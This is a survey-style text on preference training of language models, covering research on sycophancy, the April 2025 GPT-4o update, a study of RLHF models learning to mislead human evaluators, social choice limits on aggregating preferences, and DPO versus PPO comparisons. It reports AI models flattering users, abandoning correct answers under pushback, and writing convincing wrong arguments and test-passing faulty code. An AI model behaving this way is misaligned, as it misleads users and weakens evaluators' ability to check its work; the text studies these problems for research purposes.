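Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

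To see whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. When they used those features to predict which response people chose, agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, though, as no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

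A second test compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 ranked the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually ranked a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The false beliefs weren't their own, so the answers didn't flatter them, but the false answers were convincing and they couldn't look anything up.

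Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same bias in three datasets. They used an AI grader to rate how much each response agreed with the user. The grader had matched the majority human label on 92% of test items.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
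| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right, but the exceptions varied between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and took part in a project on diverse values. The results evidently depend a great deal on who judges and what they are asked to do.

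Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On opinion questions, for example, Tülu 3 sided with the user 72% of the time before any fine-tuning, 85% after supervised fine-tuning and 92% after preference training.

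These results rule out the simple explanation that models are frank until preference training makes them sycophantic, but human preferences may still be partly responsible. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Some of their sycophancy may also be inherited, because developers often take fine-tuning examples from assistants that have already been through preference training. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Some forms then increased and none disappeared, though they should have if the reward model had strongly discouraged them.

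User profiles and the rubrics given to AI judges can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with rubrics that gave those values less emphasis.

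A simple remedy is to change what the reward model rewards. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation the reward model read, it selected less sycophantic responses. On the hardest misconceptions, they used the ordinary reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, and about 75% of its choices were sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

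Developers can also add training examples in which the right response doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) and reduced sycophancy on new prompts without harming general performance. Tests of any such remedy need to include correct claims, since a model that contradicts everyone would pass a test made up only of false ones.

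### Do evaluators make more mistakes after training?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and could consult the story. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to check the model's program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

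For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
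| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed after training, but they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

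But the design had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. The policy could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

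The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It does show that people can end up approving more wrong answers when the reward comes from a judge who can't check them. Judges will be in that position more often as models take on work that few people can check.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on their own model.

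Helping the evaluators looks more promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers to questions about stories from the same collection. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without any help. The Skywork project found that giving its labelers a strict procedure, search engines and AI assistants improved its training data too.

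### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users shared examples of the model extravagantly praising trivial messages and bad decisions. In one, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation the next day and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

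The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

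A small shift in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the main reward gives the frank answer 2 points and the flattering one 1, while user ratings give them 0 and 2. If the ratings are multiplied by a weight of 0.25 and added to the main reward, the frank answer leads by 2 to 1.5, but at a weight of 0.75 the flattering answer leads by 2.5 to 2.

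Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users gave good results. But the trials measured whether people liked the model, so they could miss the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

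OpenAI withdrew the update and said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials went well. Other developers now measure sycophancy too. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions.

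### What sycophantic answers do to people

Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models misled novices who were solving problems and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident. In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about conflicts from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so training on their ratings would have reinforced the sycophancy.

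People don't always reward flattery. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, participants trusted a sycophantic assistant less. Participants could check its answers themselves, which is much harder with advice about a quarrel.

Long conversations may be riskier than single answers. In 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Washington built a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Even this user could become increasingly confident in a false belief, and neither preventing the chatbot from making things up nor warning the user in advance removed the risk. The result doesn't show how often this happens to real people. Reporters have described users who became delusional during long exchanges with ChatGPT, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that the model's "heightened sycophancy"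 had contributed to his death. These cases can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, but they involve long, personal conversations, which labelers don't see when they rate one answer at a time.

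## Whose preferences and values does the model learn?

Preference training combines many people's choices into a single model. As the data grow, people's mistakes tend to cancel out, but disagreements between people who want different things remain. The training method determines how much each person's wishes count in those disagreements. The result also depends on who provides the choices. InstructGPT, for example, learned from only about 40 contractors.

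### One score for people who disagree

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses to the same prompt:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response wins one comparison by two groups to one and loses the other by the same margin. As the section on RLHF noted, no set of scores can represent circular preferences like these. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every pair, however many comparisons the developers collect. Under the RLHF formula, equal rewards leave the policy the same as the reference model, so the groups' strong views have no effect.

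This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if there are no such cycles. It also proves that, when labelers' rankings follow a standard random model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. However, even a single cycle among thousands of mediocre responses would count, and real opinions may be more orderly than random ones.

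Even without a cycle, the reward model may not give its top score to the response that a majority prefers to every other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeler's income or values. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to another. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores.

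Suppose three labelers rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most labelers prefer A to B and A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda counting that RLHF inherits. If the developers had never sampled C, which is nobody's first choice, A would have won three to two. The labelers who favor A could also make A win by pretending to like B least, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers may have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

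### What no voting rule can do

A different voting rule would have different faults. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow added two conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B, and the order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of C. He proved that the only such rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides. The Borda count violates the second condition, as the example shows.

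*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three established voting rules each pick a different winner. Training a reward model also combines people's preferences, so developers who train one have chosen a voting rule, whether or not they meant to.

Practical reward models can violate even the condition about unanimous preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards computed as a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall may get a small, undisputed difference wrong if that improves the fit on large, disputed ones. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treated principles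 such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic can then get the higher reward. They proved that this can also happen with several more flexible types of reward model. For weighted sums, it can't happen in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large, which suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully. These constructed cases don't show how often large reward models make such errors.

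### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and minus one point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

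Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility can be lost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and multiply differences in utility by β in the Bradley-Terry model. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) With β = 5, a user choosing between a perfect and a worthless response picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time. Even so, if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility. When β is large, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad as the best guarantee possible. If the policy also has to stay near the reference model, their worst case gets exponentially worse as β increases.

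Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. For the three equal groups, the policy would give each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that, when training doesn't keep the policy close to a reference model, it varies its responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. With the five labelers, it would always give A, which two of them rank last, so the method protects minorities only where the majority has no clear favourite.

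### Who gives the feedback

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared the answers of 60 demographic groups to 1,498 questions from US opinion surveys with those of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, similarity to very conservative Americans was 0.77 for the pre-trained model davinci and 0.66 for the feedback-trained text-davinci-003. Similarity to liberals fell less, from 0.77 to 0.72.

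Similarity fell for both groups partly because text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly. These models are now old, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a chatbot writes in conversation.

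For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the replies. Many of the 8,011 conversations were about values or controversial topics. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, giving them average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, where the average rating was 54.

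Which models did well depended partly on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, one small Llama model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model gained seven in Africa. Some of this is noise, since even random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings. But choosing a model by men's ratings alone tended to leave other participants less satisfied. No model pleased everyone, and the best model for the US sample was the top choice in only 45% of the conversations it appeared in, usually alongside three others. PRISM also has gaps in who it covers, since all participants spoke English and, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), more than 65% were white and more than 40% came from the US or UK.

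A more diverse group of labelers won't help if all the responses they see are alike. If every reply to a grieving user is secular, for instance, labelers can't show that they would prefer one that affirms the user's faith. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among model-generated responses that the researchers had curated to express different values. Their choices placed them on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. In English, all 21 models tested gave answers almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of participants' scores. People's choices may look more spread out in this study than usual because the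 options were designed to differ.

When a model wrote candidate responses independently, as is usual, only 15% of sets of four included a traditional one. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. In tests with several training methods, including DPO and GRPO, models could hardly learn traditional or security-minded preferences from PRISM's responses, although 21 models had written them. They learned these preferences much better from varied responses written by a single model. The team used this prompting method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

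PLURAL covers more countries by using survey answers instead of paid comparisons. The answers come from a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. Language models turned the answers of 100 respondents from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models for five of these countries. The models' error on nine cultural measures from a different survey was up to 27.7% lower than that of strong alternatives.

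In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 evaluators judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values than other models' answers. But they saw only the prompts on which the models differed most, and they judged which answers were typical, not which they preferred. The preference pairs are all in English, and language models wrote every response, so the dataset reflects how those models turn values into advice.

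### What should a model do with disagreement?

In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three goals. For example, a model asked whether a city should have more car-free streets could lay out the main positions people hold, answer from a perspective the user names, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. Meeting one of these goals doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

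An accurate average can also hide large errors about particular groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second want more car-free streets. A model that estimates 20% support in the first group and 80% in the second gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

**Predicting a range of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict how much labelers' scores for a response will vary. In one version, each response has an average score μ and a spread s, and

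P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, 92% of choices favour A. If both spreads are 2, only 64% do. A single score per response would treat the second case as a near-tie, when in fact people disagree strongly.

The team tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which mix judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The rule comes close to giving a veto to whoever dislikes a response most. That makes sense for dangerous requests, but on a divisive political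 question every clear answer would score badly.

**Models for groups and individuals.** Another option is to give different people different answers. Jin and colleagues, who trained on WildChat conversations as described earlier, also looked at what 5,000 WildChat users seemed to want. About 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% beginner-level ones, while 50% wanted full answers and 36% short ones. Any fixed style would disappoint many of them. Jin and colleagues add a summary p of each user's preferences to the prompt during DPO, so that the policy learns π(y | x, p) instead of π(y | x). In the college example, the summary might record that a student is worried about paying, and the chatbot could mention the grant to that student without annoying the others.

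Groups are harder to describe than individuals because a label such as a nationality can evoke a stereotype. In examples about Brazil from *Whose Norms?* (2026), models put social connections ahead of queue order, while the people surveyed favoured fair procedure.

**Public input on principles.** People can also help write the principles that an AI judge applies. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched those in Anthropic's own, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's list did about as well on general tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias. The public's list left out proposals without broad support,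 so the process didn't resolve the participants' disagreements.

Short surveys can also capture only people's first thoughts. PRISM's participants also wrote principles for an AI model, but these averaged 40 words, so *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats them as "top of mind" preferences. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen to represent the population, or letting people elect or appoint someone to give feedback for them. Kirk and colleagues note that people who deliberate in a group may reach different conclusions from people asked individually.

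**Response times.** Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, try to recover the missing strength of preference from how long people take to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up as a random walk that starts at 0 and ends in a choice when it reaches +b or −b. The walk's drift v, its average change per unit of time, is the difference in utility between the two responses. Ignoring time, the chance of ending at +b is σ(2bv), as in the Bradley-Terry model, but stronger preferences also produce faster choices.

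In the grant example with b = 1, if 20% of users strongly want the information (v = 5) and 80% would slightly rather not have it (v = −0.5), the average drift is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.6, which favours including it. Yet only about 41% of choices are for including it, because nearly all of the first group choose it but only 27% of the second do. The average decision time is 0.20 for the first group and 0.92 for the second. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from its response time, and prove that the weighted average recovers the average drift even if every labeler is anonymous and makes a single choice. They also show how to estimate b from the same data.

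In simulations and on data from people choosing between rewards received at different times, the method did as well as one that knew b in advance, while a method that used only the choices stayed biased however much data it had. None of these tests involved judging text, and standard preference datasets don't record response times. Labelers also spend most of their time reading, and reading time varies with the length of the responses. A more basic problem is that the main method assumes the same b for everyone, so it would treat someone who decides quickly as someone who cares more.

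### The case against personalization

Fitting a model to each user can reinforce that user's mistakes. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models which adopt a user's perspective could deepen polarization and create echo chambers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related problem when they added user profiles, which made inappropriate agreement more common. Users may also want things that are bad for them or for others. Kirk and colleagues give the example of people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm. Personalization also gives minorities no say over the default model, and it requires companies to store more of what people tell them.

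Defenders of personalization can reply that a model without it isn't neutral, because it gives everyone the style and values that its training happened to favour. Developers can also personalize how a model explains something without changing what it presents as true. A beginner and a doctor could get different explanations of a drug's side effects with the same figures for the risk. Sycophancy tests that include user profiles, like the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, can check whether the facts stay the same.

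This reply works well for style and facts, but many requests involve neither. When a grieving user wants religious comfort, checking facts can't determine whether the model should affirm their faith. Adapting to the user seems right here, because the answer mostly concerns that person's own life. The case for adapting is weaker when the user wants help acting against someone else, as in the quarrels where sycophantic advice made people less willing to reconcile.

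### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods try to satisfy preferences more fairly, but some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that preferences should be the goal. Gabriel, who distinguished the six possible targets described at the start, argues that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so the task is to find principles they can accept as fair. He considers three ways to do this. The first is to look for principles that different moral traditions already share, which some argue include human rights. The second is to ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The third is to combine people's views by a fair procedure such as voting, to which Arrow's theorem applies.

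Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that alignment means satisfying preferences. They argue that a single scale of utility can't represent values that people find impossible to compare. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in music and one in law. If they were merely indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. A reward model would still score both careers and treat the choice as a near-tie.

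They propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on despite their different values. A tutor, for example, should sometimes withhold an answer that the student would prefer to have. In the late-assignment example, a labeler may like the email citing "unexpected challenges", but a norm against inventing excuses would rule it out regardless of who preferred it.

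The best defence of preferences treats them as evidence of values and norms rather than as the goal. A norm such as "be respectful" doesn't determine what to write to a particular professor, and people's judgements of actual replies help to fill in the detail. Sparrow's labelers did something like this when they judged whether a reply broke a specific rule. Preferences also provide a check on whoever writes the norms. A developer who overrides people's choices in the name of their deeper values needs evidence of those values, and much of it will again come from what people say and choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept most of this, since they think preferences arise from people's values and reasons, but they object to treating preferences as final.

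The quality of this evidence depends on how people gave it. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important in the initial survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. The study's design may explain part of the gap, but developers still have to decide which answer better reflects what people value. They would probably learn more by asking participants about the mismatch and letting them revise either answer than by collecting another round of comparisons.

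## Which matters more, the feedback or the method that uses it?

When developers train on a fixed set of preference pairs, the choice of pairs usually matters much more than the choice of loss function. But getting feedback on the model's current responses, instead of on older ones or another model's, can also help a great deal. *Bridging the Gap* concluded in 2023 that the benefit of human feedback "seems to be in the feedback itself". Its evidence was that many methods had each beaten a model trained without feedback. This evidence was indirect, since few experiments had compared the methods with one another, and the survey called for a larger study. Several teams have since made such comparisons.

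### Comparisons on the same model

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the PPO training they ran. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found PPO better on both chat and programming. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model or an automatic test labels them, and DPO training resumes. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each algorithm on each of five datasets of labelled pairs.

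Two newer comparisons cover more methods. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared never updating the model that writes the training responses with updating it every few steps or at every step. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used the same software to run eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes.

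In the table, "fixed" means all the responses existed before training began, and "fresh" means the model wrote new ones during training.

| Comparison | Model | Test | Before | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | Chat, scored by a separate reward model | 0.532 | DPO 0.611 | Iterative DPO 0.678; PPO 0.718 |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama, 34B | Programming contest problems solved | 15.2% | DPO 0.0% | Iterative DPO 3.2%; PPO 22.4% |
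| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2, 13B | Benchmark average, Chatbot Arena pairs | 56.8 | DPO 54.7 | PPO 55.9 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2, 13B | Benchmark average, UltraFeedback pairs | 56.8 | DPO 61.0 | PPO 62.2 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 27.3% | DPO 53.2% | Online DPO 83.1%; GRPO 75.2% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Competition mathematics | 47.4% | DPO 53.7% | DPO and GRPO, 57.2–58.9% |
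| Li | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Grade-school mathematics | 31.2% | SimPO 38.7%; DPO 49.1% | GRPO variant 58.0% |
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Grade-school mathematics | 75.8% | DPO 83.9%; SimPO 85.8% | Not tested |

Ivison and colleagues tested the 2023 conclusion most directly. On the same dataset, PPO beat DPO by 0.1 to 1.2 points, while switching between the five datasets with the same algorithm changed the average score by 6.3 points. Across all 14 datasets tested with DPO, the averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and some preference data left the model worse than before. Votes from Chatbot Arena in 2024 did the most damage, cutting the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Dataset size mattered little, since about 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer worked as well as about 159,000 from HH-RLHF.

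GPT-4, not people, rated each response on several aspects in UltraFeedback, the best dataset. So the feedback mattered more than the algorithm, but it didn't have to come directly from people.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, reports that better data gave an 8% gain in the same experiment and PPO gave 2.5%. Each figure is the largest gain in a different skill, so their ratio means little, but better data also helped more than PPO in the overall averages.

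Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each five times. None was significantly better. ORPO, a variant that adds ordinary imitation, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. That may be a real improvement, but it was too small to pass the strict threshold that 19 comparisons require. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default for most developers.

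### Why the results differ

PPO has many settings, and poor ones can make it look useless or even harmful. Xu and colleagues used a 34-billion-parameter model that solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts before reinforcement learning. A basic version of PPO cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On chat, however, the basic version already scored 0.706, well above DPO, so tuning doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods.

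In the programming contests, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, while PPO learned from tests of the model's own programs. The DPO model wrote meaningless code. A mismatch between model and data also hurt DPO on the Safe RLHF data, where only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and iterative DPO then raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5%, and its answers were much more helpful.

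SimPO was the worst of the preference methods Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the scoring probably explains much of it. The test's strict rule counts an answer only if it appears in a set format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under this rule and 62.9% under a lenient one. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points under the strict rule, but Li's figures for the effect of formatting imply a lead of only about 0.6 points under the lenient one. On harder competition problems, where Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another.

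Lanchantin and colleagues had two AI judges score the same models on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 Turbo scored online DPO above GRPO, 62.8 to 59.1, while GPT-4o scored GRPO higher, 54.3 to 50.4. Both judges scored DPO trained on fixed responses far lower, so that result is more reliable than any ranking of online DPO and GRPO.

### Why fresh responses help

Xu and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong with fixed data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only preference pair says that A beats B. If the policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the DPO loss is

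loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This loss is zero whenever b is zero. It is therefore zero for a policy that always writes A, and also for one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, although nobody has judged C. In reinforcement learning, a policy that drifted towards C would start writing it, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would count against the drift. The reward model might overrate C too, but training would have a chance to correct the drift.

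Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this with small T5 models and a larger model standing in for human judges. They compared offline and online training, using the IPO loss and the same labelled pairs for both. The offline version trained on those pairs directly. The online version first used them to train a preference model, which then labelled the policy's own responses. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four tasks. Both versions had the same information from the judge, so the improvement here came from how the method used it.

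The team then tried to give the offline version the same advantages. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training on most tasks. Pairs written by the strong final policy didn't help much either. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. Comparisons seem most useful when the policy might plausibly write those responses at that point in training.

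The policy trained offline learned to pick the better response in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs, while the online policies stayed near chance. Yet the online policies wrote better text. Increasing the policy to 11 billion parameters narrowed the quality gap but did not close it.

Tang and colleagues used small, old models, but newer results from Lanchantin and colleagues agree with theirs. In the newer experiments, even the fixed responses came from the starting model, and the same reward model labelled all the responses. But updating the response generator every 10 steps raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.2% with fixed responses to 81.6%, nearly as high as updating it at every step. For mathematics, updating it every 100 steps was enough. Less frequent updates make training more efficient, because many machines can generate responses in bulk between updates.

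Fresh responses don't always make DPO work. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, iterative DPO did worse than no preference training, even though tests labelled the programs almost perfectly. On one of the two benchmarks, when all of the model's attempts at a problem failed, the researchers used the dataset's solution as the chosen response, so the training data again included text the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, which may help to explain why their version worked.

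These experiments don't fully separate feedback from method. The algorithm determines whether the judge sees current responses, but the improvement is in the feedback. People can't label a new batch every ten steps, so frequent updates depend on an automatic judge.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs. The first widely used test, RewardBench, became a poor predictor of results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results.

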